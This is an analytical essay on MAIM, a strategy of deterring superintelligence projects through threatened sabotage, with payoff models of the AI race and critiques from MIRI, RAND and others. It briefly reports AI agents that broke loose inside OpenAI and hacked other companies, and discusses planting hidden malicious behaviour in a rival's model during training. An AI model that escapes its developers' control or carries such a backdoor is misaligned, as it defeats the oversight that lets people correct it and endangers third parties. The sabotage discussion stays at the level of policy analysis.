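If deterrence depends on states being able to disable each other's projects, a state weakens it by making its own project invulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with missile defence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their defences because a well-defended state might be tempted to strike first. The paper recommends similar understandings against fortifying large data centres, since even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival.

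Hendrycks therefore advises AI companies to secure their models against terrorists and criminals, but not to try to keep out a superpower. He told Frazier and colleagues that the attempt would take many years, deprive the companies of many of their foreign researchers and make the balance less stable. He noted that during the Cold War, states sometimes let each other observe their activities for the sake of stability, and the Open Skies Treaty later let them fly over each other's territory.

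Several other measures are meant to keep an attack on an AI project from turning into a war. One is to make the escalation ladder clear to everyone. A government that discovers hackers in its data centres is less likely to conclude wrongly that an invasion is coming if the great powers have already discussed what they would do about a dangerous AI project, and in what order. Each side's readiness to carry out the threat should also be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it and know that the other knows it.

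Another is to build large data centres far from cities. Nuclear planners sometimes targeted military bases rather than cities, and Hendrycks wants AI powers to make the same choice possible. If the power station beside a data centre also supplies a city, disabling it also blacks out the city. A remote centre with its own power supply lets an attacker stop the project while harming fewer people, which gives the victim less reason to escalate.

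Inspections would help states tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI services. If rivals might attack any large data centre, a state gains little safety by avoiding the most dangerous research. But governments and companies don't want foreign inspectors to read their code. The paper suggests having an AI system examine the code and commands at the site instead, an idea it calls "speculative but increasingly plausible". The system might report only whether the facility was keeping to the agreed limits, and it could forget what it had seen more easily than a human inspector could. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention ways to verify where AI chips are.

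Finally, the authors want to keep large numbers of AI chips away from reckless governments and extremist groups, because a clear escalation ladder does little to deter an opponent who doesn't weigh harm against gain. TIME's essay recommends treating the chips more like uranium by keeping close records of where they go, limiting what they can do and giving federal agencies powers to shut down smuggling.

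MAIM combines features of virtual nuclear deterrence and cyber deterrence. Like virtual nuclear deterrence, it applies before a decisive weapon exists, when states are watching each other's factories and laboratories. But under virtual nuclear deterrence, each state threatens to build the same weapon if another cheats, so its own facilities have to survive an attack. Under MAIM, each state threatens to stop a rival from building the weapon at all, which requires the rival's facilities to be vulnerable. Mazarr worried that inspectors would reveal the location of plants that had to be protected, but under MAIM an inspection that shows a rival what to disable would support the deterrent. MAIM shares its preferred weapon, the cyber attack, with cyber deterrence. Crosston proposed crippling a country's infrastructure after that country had attacked, whereas MAIM would mostly use cyber attacks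 to stop a particular project in advance.

### Prediction and advice

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes one claim about the current state of the world and another about what governments should do. On the first, the abstract states that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", and the main text calls it the default. The paper's answers to common questions are more cautious, stating that this kind of deterrence "may soon exist" and that the authors are not advocating attacks. The essay in TIME also says that states will enter it "soon". Two weeks after publication, Hendrycks said he was describing "where the world might be at later" and did not think the idea had yet come to China's attention.

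It is easier to defend the more cautious claim that powerful states could probably have disrupted one another's AI projects in 2025. Deterrence also requires governments to fear superintelligence and to expect sabotage if they pursue it. In April 2025, MIRI asked why there were still no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Secret sabotage might explain part of this, but a threat can't deter a government that doesn't know about it.

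American policy in 2026 did not suggest that the country felt deterred. In September President Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins", which Common Dreams contrasts with the paper's warning that an open bid for a monopoly would provoke sabotage. The article also cites his executive order of November 2025, which compared the urgency of the country's AI effort to that of the Manhattan Project. Neither is clearly a bid for sole possession of superintelligence, so they are only modest evidence against the paper's claim. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists a national AI deterrence strategy among the gaps in American policy. The strategy it describes would threaten sanctions and other penalties against states that steal American AI models or attack American AI infrastructure, and would therefore discourage the attacks on which MAIM depends.

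Delaney estimated the probability of the prediction in three steps. He gave a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gave a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, which he described as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. But as he defined them, the first two steps already produce that delay, with a combined probability of 42 percent. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance that the United States also backs down. All these figures are his own judgments, and he stresses that an arrangement that emerged this way might not last without reliable verification.

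The paper recommends deliberately preserving mutual vulnerability and making it safer. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the default as "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack when they see fit, and they want to make it more predictable. On this reading, the temptation to sabotage exists by default, but governments would have to build stable deterrence.

Someone could accept the paper's prediction and draw the opposite conclusion. Delaney points out that an American who wanted the United States to win the race might respond to the prospect of Chinese sabotage by fortifying data centres and threatening severe retaliation. The prediction does not settle whether MAIM is preferable, which depends on how likely MAIM is to cause a nuclear war, how bad that war would be, whether a slower pace would make AI safer, and how one regards a future shared with China.

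The two claims are hard to separate in practice, because deterrence depends on what governments believe about each other. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* complained that the paper presents what its authors want as inevitable and tries to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. That is a fair criticism of the abstract, but Hendrycks and colleagues also say that states need only recognise their situation for deterrence to begin. If that is right, persuading governments that MAIM exists would be one way of bringing it about.

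## Which of the earlier problems carry over to AI

Persuading governments that MAIM exists would achieve little if the threat of sabotage did not deter them. Within weeks of the proposal's publication, critics began comparing it with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger and weapons that survive a first strike. They judged that MAIM lacks four of these and may lack the other three. David Abecassis wrote MIRI's critique. In March 2025, RAND published another by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Mazarr's own plan for virtual nuclear arsenals had faced several of the same problems in the 1990s. He later restated the RAND critique's main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

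Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these critics in September 2025. They find the nuclear comparison unhelpful because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so a state would not need forces that could survive a first strike. They are right that a threat can lack some features of nuclear deterrence and still deter. But the threat deters only if sabotage is likely enough to succeed, and an example with invented numbers shows how likely it must be.

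### How reliable sabotage has to be

Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100. It values holding back at 20, because it can then go on developing ordinary AI in safety. If a rival's sabotage ends its project, it loses 10. Let s be the chance that the sabotage succeeds. If the state is otherwise sure to finish, its project is worth

100(1 − s) − 10s = 100 − 110s.

This is less than 20 only when s is above 80/110, or about 73 percent, so sabotage that works two times in three would do a lot of damage but would not deter this state.

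Deterrence also depends on the value of restraint. Rehman and his co-authors objected that a state which halts its AI development loses its programme, just as it would if a rival sabotaged it. If restraint were worth −10, the same as being sabotaged, the state would lose nothing by continuing, even if sabotage were certain. MAIM avoids this problem to the extent that it forbids only the most dangerous work. If the permitted work raised the value of restraint from 20 to 40, sabotage would need only a 55 percent chance of success to deter the state.

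### Why the threat may be believable

MAIM suffers less from the commitment problem than nuclear retaliation does. A government that sabotages a dangerous project prevents the outcome it fears, so it still has a reason to act when the time comes. In the TIME essay's example, Beijing is on the verge of superintelligence, ahead of the American companies. The United States would be in danger whether or not Beijing could control what it was building, and might rationally threaten cyber attacks on Chinese data centres.

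This advantage depends on how firmly a government believes in the danger. In the earlier game between the United States and China, American superintelligence was certain to lead to domination, a loss of 50 for China, so China preferred sabotage as long as the chance of war was below about 49 percent. If China thinks domination is only 20 percent likely, its average loss from doing nothing falls to 10, and it should risk sabotage only if the chance of war is below 9 percent.

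There are reasons to expect such doubts. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, is not yet the guiding goal in China that it is in Silicon Valley. It adds that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and power, and might not always succeed.

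The victim can also threaten to respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack, so China might have to risk nuclear war to sabotage an American project. But the United States would gain little by starting a war over a project it had already lost, so this counter-threat has a credibility problem that MAIM avoids. The sanctions that *AI Security Priorities* recommends would be a more credible threat, but they might not stop a government that feared for its survival.

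Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more willing to use sabotage as they understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. This may happen, but until it does, a government could have the means and a good reason to sabotage a project and still not do so.

### Finishing before the attack

The incentive to move first takes an unusual form under MAIM. Mazarr argues that a state could prevent a rival's attack by reaching superintelligence before the attack comes. The state therefore has a reason to hurry and to hide its progress, and its rival has a reason to attack before the project succeeds or becomes too well protected.

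In a nuclear standoff, a secure second strike removes most of the gain from moving first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds no equivalent in the race to AGI, because it assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. If the winner lost control of its AI, the loser would suffer too.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon disputes the assumption of total dominance, arguing that even a state with AGI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. Nobody could test such a complex attack in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems disconnected from outside networks. The winner of the race would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. If Fearon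 is right, states have less to gain by racing and less reason to sabotage each other. But in another chapter, Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government could launch a preventive attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible.

The builder's gain from hurrying depends on how long the last stage takes. MIRI warned that an intelligence recursion might go too fast for rivals to detect and respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Suppose a rival's spies have a 20 percent chance of discovering the recursion each week, and the rival then needs two weeks to act. If the recursion takes three weeks, only a discovery in the first week comes in time, so the chance of stopping it is 20 percent. If it takes six months, the chance is above 99 percent. The recursion would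 have to take at least eight weeks for the chance to pass the 73 percent threshold in the example above, even if sabotage never failed.

MAIM would have a different problem if AI improved itself very slowly, because rivals could keep up and would have less reason to attack. Delaney thinks the process is likely to take months to years, which would give China time to notice and respond. MAIM is most plausible at this intermediate speed, but no government can be sure beforehand how fast AI would improve itself.

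### Announcing the means of sabotage

In models of cyber conflict, a cyber weapon is hard to use as a threat because proof that it exists helps the target disable it. Under MAIM, a state that showed it had access to a rival's data centre would probably lose that access. It might not need to show its access, though. Hendrycks and Khoja say that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on AI data centres, so a builder has good reason to assume they have done so. But a builder that assumes this will also look for the intruders.

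AI may make software flaws easier to find. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that by March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack as well as a nation-state. In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing to try to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. If defenders use such models to repair their software, prepared intrusions will not last as long. In the earlier example, a weapon relied on four flaws, each with a 90 percent chance of lasting another year, so the weapon had a 66 percent chance. If AI cuts the chance for each flaw to 50 percent, the weapon's chance falls to 6 percent.

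Attackers can use AI to find new flaws too, and a state that can quickly replace an intrusion loses little by revealing one. There is little evidence yet about whether AI will do more to repair flaws or to replace lost intrusions. Meanwhile, short-lived weapons increase the temptation to strike early. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the owner of a short-lived cyber weapon often does best by using it immediately, which here could mean attacking an AI project before it is clearly dangerous.

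Delaney suggests one kind of sabotage that might work even if nobody could confirm it. China could hide malicious behaviour in an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes. The claim would work only if American engineers couldn't rule it out, and a state that made such claims too often would lose credibility.

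Physical threats don't have this problem, because a data centre stays vulnerable to missiles after its owner learns of the danger. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that on 1 March 2026, during the war in the Gulf, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted banks, businesses and consumer services in the region. They show that a government at war will attack such buildings, but not that China could destroy data centres in Virginia or Texas.

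A state can announce that it can use missiles without weakening the threat, but it can't do the same with the cyber attacks that *Superintelligence Strategy* prefers. The problem therefore carries over to the part of MAIM that matters most.

### Finding the project instead of the culprit

After a cyber attack, the victim may not know whom to punish. But under MAIM, a state usually knows which rivals are capable of building superintelligence, and the threat of sabotage can deter a builder even if it would never learn who sabotaged it. Anonymity may even help the saboteur, because a victim that can't identify its attacker can't easily retaliate. Mueller warns in his chapter that, for this reason, covert cyber attacks, sabotage and assassinations would be hard to deter with threats of punishment.

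But anonymous sabotage is a poor way to send a message. Iran at first blamed faulty parts for the damage done by Stuxnet, and an AI company might likewise blame a failed training run on its own engineers, repair the damage and continue. Even if it recognised the sabotage, it could blame the wrong state, for example if Russia attacked an American project and left evidence pointing to China. The culprit might also not be a government. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents that had broken loose within OpenAI began hacking other companies in July 2026. During a crisis, a government could easily mistake such an incident for an attack by a rival.

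A rival's progress is harder to judge. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers might spread a training run across many sites or hide a data centre underground. Even if a rival saw the data centre, it might not be able to tell how dangerous the AI inside was. According to MIRI, developers themselves can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model's abilities can improve considerably after its initial training. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge all this from outside, relying partly on the opinions of the people it was spying on.

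Under MAIM, states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state that can't see a rival's progress doesn't know when to carry out the threat, and so has little leverage to demand an inspection. The state could make a threat unrelated to AI instead, but that would be closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to start with ordinary espionage and develop into verification as states come to prefer it to an all-out race. That avoids the circularity if espionage is good enough at the beginning.

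Inspection would not end the problem, because a state could cheat in secret while its rivals kept to an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development and points out that computing power keeps growing while the most advanced AI stands still. In one case, a state six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could secretly catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring that state would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of discovering the cheating each month, they have a 72 percent chance of discovering it within 12 months but only 37 percent within 4.4.

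Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, argued that poor observation and sudden jumps in AI ability would make MAIM unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both make conflict more likely, but say they would do so in a race to superintelligence even without MAIM. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM causes the danger, but it doesn't help a state decide whether to attack. A strategy that relies on well-timed attacks also suffers more from bad intelligence than one that doesn't.

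### When sabotage only delays the project

Cyber attacks have seldom done enough damage to make a government give way. MIRI doubts that sabotage of AI would do much better. Developers closely track a model's performance during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore a copy saved before it began. Malware that destroys computers would have trouble reaching all of them, because different organisations operate them and their hardware varies. The defender could also switch off the power before the damage spread. Missiles would also have trouble reaching every target. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

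Abecassis also observed war games called Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which the American and Chinese teams often covertly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but he had never seen a game in which espionage, cyber attacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He acknowledged that this was a limited sample. The results of war games also depend on their designers' assumptions about how well sabotage works.

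Lasting damage is harder to inflict when computing power is growing. Suppose a country's capacity doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it but leaves the supply of new chips intact. Over the next year, new chips add as much capacity as the country had before the attack, bringing it to 110 percent of that level. The country is then about ten months behind its original schedule, and a year later it is only about four months behind. Attacks on chip factories would have longer-lasting effects, but they would not stop a project that already had the chips it needed.

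Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence could slow AI for a while but probably could not stop it permanently. Suppose that, in the earlier example, successful sabotage only delays the project, and superintelligence is still worth 70 when it arrives. After subtracting the loss of 10, the state gets 60, three times the value of restraint, so the threat would not deter it even if the sabotage were certain to work.

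The delay may also let a rival catch up. If both then finish together, neither can dominate, and the result is worth 20 to the builder, the same as restraint. If the rival finishes first and dominates, the result is worth −50. Sabotage lowers the builder's payoff by another 10 in either case.

| What successful sabotage does | Value to the builder | Chance of success needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
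| Ends the project | −10 | 73% |
| Delays it, but the builder still finishes first | 60 | No chance is high enough |
| Delays it until both finish together | 10 | 89% |
| Delays it until the rival finishes first | −60 | 50% |

A delay that makes the builder lose its lead can thus be a stronger deterrent than the end of the project. A six-month delay would put the United States behind if it led by four months, but would change little if it led by two years. Rivals would therefore find it hardest to deter a builder with a large lead, which is the one they have the most reason to fear. According to a reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a small lead in time may become a large lead in ability during a recursion, which would partly solve this problem. Stealing a model is also arguably a kind of sabotage, according to the same reply, because it narrows the gap even though it destroys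 nothing.

The table's last row assumes that the rival will hold back if the builder does. If the rival races anyway, restraint also ends in domination and is worth −50 to the builder. Sabotage would then need a 94 percent chance of success to deter. So a state that sabotages its rival while continuing to race gives the rival little reason to stop. Delaney thinks this would probably provoke the United States into escalating, but that a China worried enough to use sabotage would probably also accept limits on its own AI.

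Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. Threats against the riskiest methods could steer the state towards safer ones. The state would also have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but they wouldn't stop the project, and other states would still have to decide what to do next. MIRI fears that they would attack targets unrelated to AI, which would make MAIM a threat of punishment and make war more likely.

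### Deciding when to attack

A nuclear launch is a single event that both sides would recognise, but superintelligence may come in small steps. MIRI considers Hendrycks's suggested red line, fully automated AI research, dangerously late and hard to define, because AI can take over a little more of the research each year. Developers might also move towards automated research without aiming at it, since a model that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too.

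The result is the same salami slicing that makes small cyber intrusions hard to deter. In the game between the United States and China, suppose sabotage has a 20 percent chance of starting a war, which lowers China's expected payoff by about 21. If each American step raises the chance of domination by five percentage points, it lowers that payoff by only 2.5. China should not respond to any single step with sabotage, but by the ninth step the combined loss justifies it. China would therefore need an accurate count of steps it can barely observe.

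CNAS warns that AGI may emerge without a distinct or observable moment of arrival. It advises the United States to hold an exercise to test when and how the country might intervene to stop China, which suggests American officials had not decided this by August 2026. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields. He thinks this would calm leaders, because no single step would give one country absolute power. If they believed one could, they might watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and attack by mistake.

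Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs an exact line. They point out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyber attack without defining what counts as one, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. Delaney adds that Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but would probably be more aggressive if they knew that no NATO country would.

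The power grid is weak evidence, since the lack of such an attack has other good explanations. The aircraft example is better, but everyone can see an aircraft cross a border. Still, an uncertain threat can deter. If a builder thinks there is a one in ten chance that its next step will trigger an attack that lowers its payoff by 60, it should take the step only if the step itself adds more than 6. Schelling recommended this kind of threat, which leaves something to chance.

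Vagueness also makes restraint less safe. If a state doesn't know which projects might provoke an attack, its rivals might attack one it considers harmless. This raises r, the chance of punishment without an offence, in the inequality pG < K + (q − r)C. Hendrycks and Khoja would use continuing talks to reduce the uncertainty, and mild sabotage as a warning if talks failed. The warning could work if the victim recognised the sabotage and understood the reason for it.

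MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could more easily see when someone crossed such a line and would have more time to respond, but it would forbid more of the useful work that makes restraint attractive. If the value of restraint fell from 20 to 10 in the earlier example, the required chance of successful sabotage would rise from 73 to 82 percent.

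The choice of line also affects how long the uncertainty lasts. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the 2025 collection that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. If so, MAIM could prolong the dangerous period by slowing AI down. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is the danger, because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps and colleagues leave this disagreement open. The case for MAIM depends on Brundage being closer to the truth, or on inspections removing much of the uncertainty that Kreps fears.

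The lack of a clear threshold seems to be the most serious problem that AI deterrence inherits from cyber deterrence. A state might be unable to respond in time if it sets the threshold too late, or might start a war over a project that was never dangerous if it sets it too early.

### Unequal rivals

The word "mutual" in MAIM suggests that each side can do about as much damage to the other, but the sides are far from equal in computing power. Estimates by Zakaria and Corvino, compared with chip sales data from the research group Epoch AI, put China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 14 percent. This figure is rough because information about China's share is sparse.

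The threat of sabotage works best against the weaker side. The 73 percent threshold was for a state that was sure to succeed if nobody interfered. Suppose a state that is behind has only a 30 percent chance of reaching superintelligence first, and also loses 10 if it fails without being sabotaged. Its project has an expected value of 23, barely more than the 20 from restraint, so sabotage with a 9 percent chance of success is enough to deter it. The United States could therefore deter China fairly easily, while China would need much more reliable sabotage to deter the United States. But China has more to fear from an American project than the United States does from a Chinese one, which is likely to lose the race.

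A country with few chips also needs longer to catch up in secret, which gives foreign spies more time to discover its progress. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might leave it behind even if it stole the best American models. The shortage therefore makes theft less useful to China as an alternative to sabotage, and it also makes sabotage by the United States less urgent.

The leader has more to gain from protecting its own projects than from leaving them vulnerable for the sake of stability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI more resilient, partly to avoid interruptions to American progress. If the United States followed this advice and China could not do the same, the imbalance would grow, and China's remaining options would tend to be the more violent ones.

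The American advantage has a weak point in Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips come from. China could interrupt this supply much more easily than strike data centres in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would increase the chance of a crisis over Taiwan turning into a war, citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced AI. Delaney adds that once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish.

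States with little advanced AI may be the hardest to restrain. They can't expect to win the race, and their rivals can't deter them from sabotage by threatening AI projects they don't have. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They hope MAIM's inspections and agreed limits would prevent this. For that to work, the United States and China would have to convince Russia, as well as each other, that neither was about to build superintelligence alone.

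## Models of the AI race, and strategies that do without sabotage, 2025 to 2026

An early objection to MAIM was that no threat of sabotage could outweigh the prize of superintelligence. One version, called the "Jackpot Jinx", uses a game in which two states can each cooperate by developing AI at a moderate pace, defect by racing to superintelligence, or attack the other's project. The state that gets superintelligence first receives an infinite payoff, while the other's outcome can be anything from ruin to a payoff almost as large. Cooperation brings only a finite payoff, so defecting seems better whatever the rival does.

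The infinite value placed on superintelligence determines the result in advance. Any chance of getting it has infinite expected value, so a state would go ahead even if sabotage ruined 999,999 of every million projects. But a state that holds back now may still get superintelligence in twenty years, and any chance of that gives holding back infinite expected value too. The game then gives no reason to prefer either choice.

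The objection is partly right if the prize is finite. In an earlier example, a state valued superintelligence at 100 and restraint at 20, and lost 10 if a rival sabotaged its project, so sabotage needed a 73 percent chance of success to deter it. If the prize is 1,000 and restraint is still worth 20, sabotage needs a 97 percent chance. But whatever makes the prize larger probably makes restraint more valuable too, because ordinary AI would be worth more and the state might share in superintelligence later. The required chance depends much more on the ratio between the two values than on the size of the prize. If restraint is always worth a fifth of the prize, the required chance never rises above 80 percent, however large the prize.

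### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, uses a finite prize and adds the possibility of disaster. Two states race to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of AGI if it is safe, I the cost of building it, and π the chance that it is safe. If it is not, both states suffer a loss of D. S is the share of V that goes to whichever state comes second. On average, the state that deploys first gets

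(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the state that follows gets

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever

(1 − 2S)πV > I.

Suppose that AGI costs 10 to build and is 90 percent likely to be safe, that a catastrophe would cost each state 1,000, and that second place is worth nothing. A state then prefers leading to following if the prize is worth more than about 11, but it can expect a net gain from leading only if the prize is worth more than about 122. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 50, for example, the leader can expect to lose 65 and the follower 100, so each state races to lead despite the expected loss. If a catastrophe would cost each state 10,000 instead of 1,000, the lower limit stays at about 11 and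 the upper one rises to about 1,122.

Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each state thinks it is the more careful one. If a state believes its own AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 85 percent, reaching AGI first lowers its expected loss from catastrophe by 5 percent of 1,000, or 50. That is more than the cost of 10, so the state would deploy AGI even if it had no other use for it. Both states can reason this way, though they can't both be right.

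Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. There V is the value of a successful first strike, I the cost of launching it, D the damage from retaliation, and π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. A state that waits survives and gets 0, so it should strike only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With I = 10 and D = 1,000, the threshold depends heavily on how well the enemy's weapons would survive.

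| Chance that a first strike disarms the enemy (π) | Prize needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9,100 |
| 50% | 1,020 |
| 90% | 122 |

A more destructive war also raises the threshold, whereas in the AGI race the size of the catastrophe does not affect who deploys first.

The 122 in the last row equals the upper limit of the suicide region and comes from the same formula. The two situations differ only in what happens to a state that waits. It is safe in the nuclear standoff, but in the race its rival deploys AGI anyway, with the same risk of catastrophe, so waiting makes it no safer.

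That assumption is stronger than it may look. Suppose the prize is worth 50 and a state thinks there is a chance r that its rival will deploy if the state waits. Waiting is then worth −100r, since the state suffers the expected loss only if the rival deploys, while deploying is still worth −65. The state should wait unless r is above 65 percent. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000, it should wait unless r is above 96.5 percent. The race has become another assurance game, in which the size of the catastrophe matters again and a larger one encourages restraint.

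Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing, which James Fearon disputed. The model's own formulas show how much depends on it.

| Share of the prize for second place | A state deploys if the prize exceeds | Deploying brings an average gain if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 122 |
| 25% | 22 | 163 |
| 40% | 56 | 204 |
| 47.6% | 233 | 233 |

The suicide region disappears only when second place is worth about nine tenths as much as first. If Fearon is right that the loser would keep a modest share, the race becomes somewhat less reckless but doesn't stop. The belief that the rival will go ahead regardless affects the result more than the size of the loser's share does.

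Tan suggests a treaty to make the shares more equal by obliging the winner to distribute some of its gains. Tan also suggests a deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. To close the gap completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay. A smaller deposit would still help, because a cost that falls only on the leader does not cancel out.

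Sabotage also harms only the leader. The model leaves it out, but it is easy to add. Suppose the prize is worth 50, and a successful attack ends the leader's project and lets the rival deploy instead. Sabotage then deters the leader if it works more than 78 percent of the time, however bad a catastrophe would be. The model therefore does not prove that MAIM would fail, though for a prize of 500 sabotage would have to work more than 98 percent of the time.

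In the model, the effect of inspections depends on how close the two states are to AGI. While both are years away, proof that the rival is far behind lets a state take its time. Near the end, a state that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. The paper also says its model explains why the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of disaster. It might, but governments that didn't believe the warnings would have behaved the same way.

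### Models in which restraint can be stable

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), both countries choose their pace before the race begins. Each can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks. The first to finish gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, the extra danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

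The following table uses A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 30. Each cell lists the first country's average payoff first.

| | Country 2 keeps to the baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps to the baseline | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

Neither country gains by leaving the top left cell, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is stable too, although it is worse for both. If c were only 10, a country that accelerated alone would get 66 instead of 46, and each would do better by accelerating whatever the other did. That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up worse off because neither can afford to hold back. The dividing line is

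c = (0.5 − x)(A − B),

which here is 16. The right-hand side is what a country gains on average by accelerating, before it counts the danger.

Even above that line, a country in this example should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival is accelerating is below 1 − 16/c. That is 47 percent if c is 30 and 84 percent if c is 100. If the rival is certain to accelerate, the country incurs c whatever it does, so it gains 16 by accelerating too, however large c is. This is the cancellation effect again. Tan explains the difference in much the same way, saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while his own model takes the rival's acceleration as given.

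The cancellation depends on two reckless countries being no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues list among their assumptions that might be wrong. If one accelerating country causes each side a loss of 30 and two cause each side a loss of 50, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 14 by holding back and 10 by joining in. It should then hold back whatever the rival does.

In a second version of the game, the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI, and meanwhile they earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. Each can then threaten to accelerate in every later round if the other accelerates once. Virtual nuclear deterrence relies on a similar threat, that a state will rearm if its rival does. Suppose c is 10, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, and that a country earns 3 a year if both hold back, 2 if both accelerate and 5 if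 it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, continuing to hold back is worth 72 and accelerating first is worth about 64. If the chance is 80 percent, holding back is worth 61 and accelerating first 64. The threat no longer deters once the chance passes about 59 percent a year, because AGI would probably arrive before the punishment.

The model keeps that chance constant. If the chance rises as the technology advances, both countries may foresee the year in which the bargain stops benefiting them, which gives them less reason to keep it before then. Each would also have to notice when the other accelerated, so the bargain needs good monitoring, as MAIM does.

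Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result for a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each state either races or pauses. If a state that raced wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent, and if a state that paused wins, it is zero. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. The greater the technological uncertainty in the model, the less a state improves its chances of winning by cutting corners.

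The thresholds below are for two equally capable states.

| Assumptions | Mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A government that thinks catastrophe would be no worse than defeat (C = 0) will race. If a government thinks the gap between defeat and human extinction is ten times the gap between victory and defeat, it should pause even if its rival doesn't. Between the two thresholds, the states are again in an assurance game.

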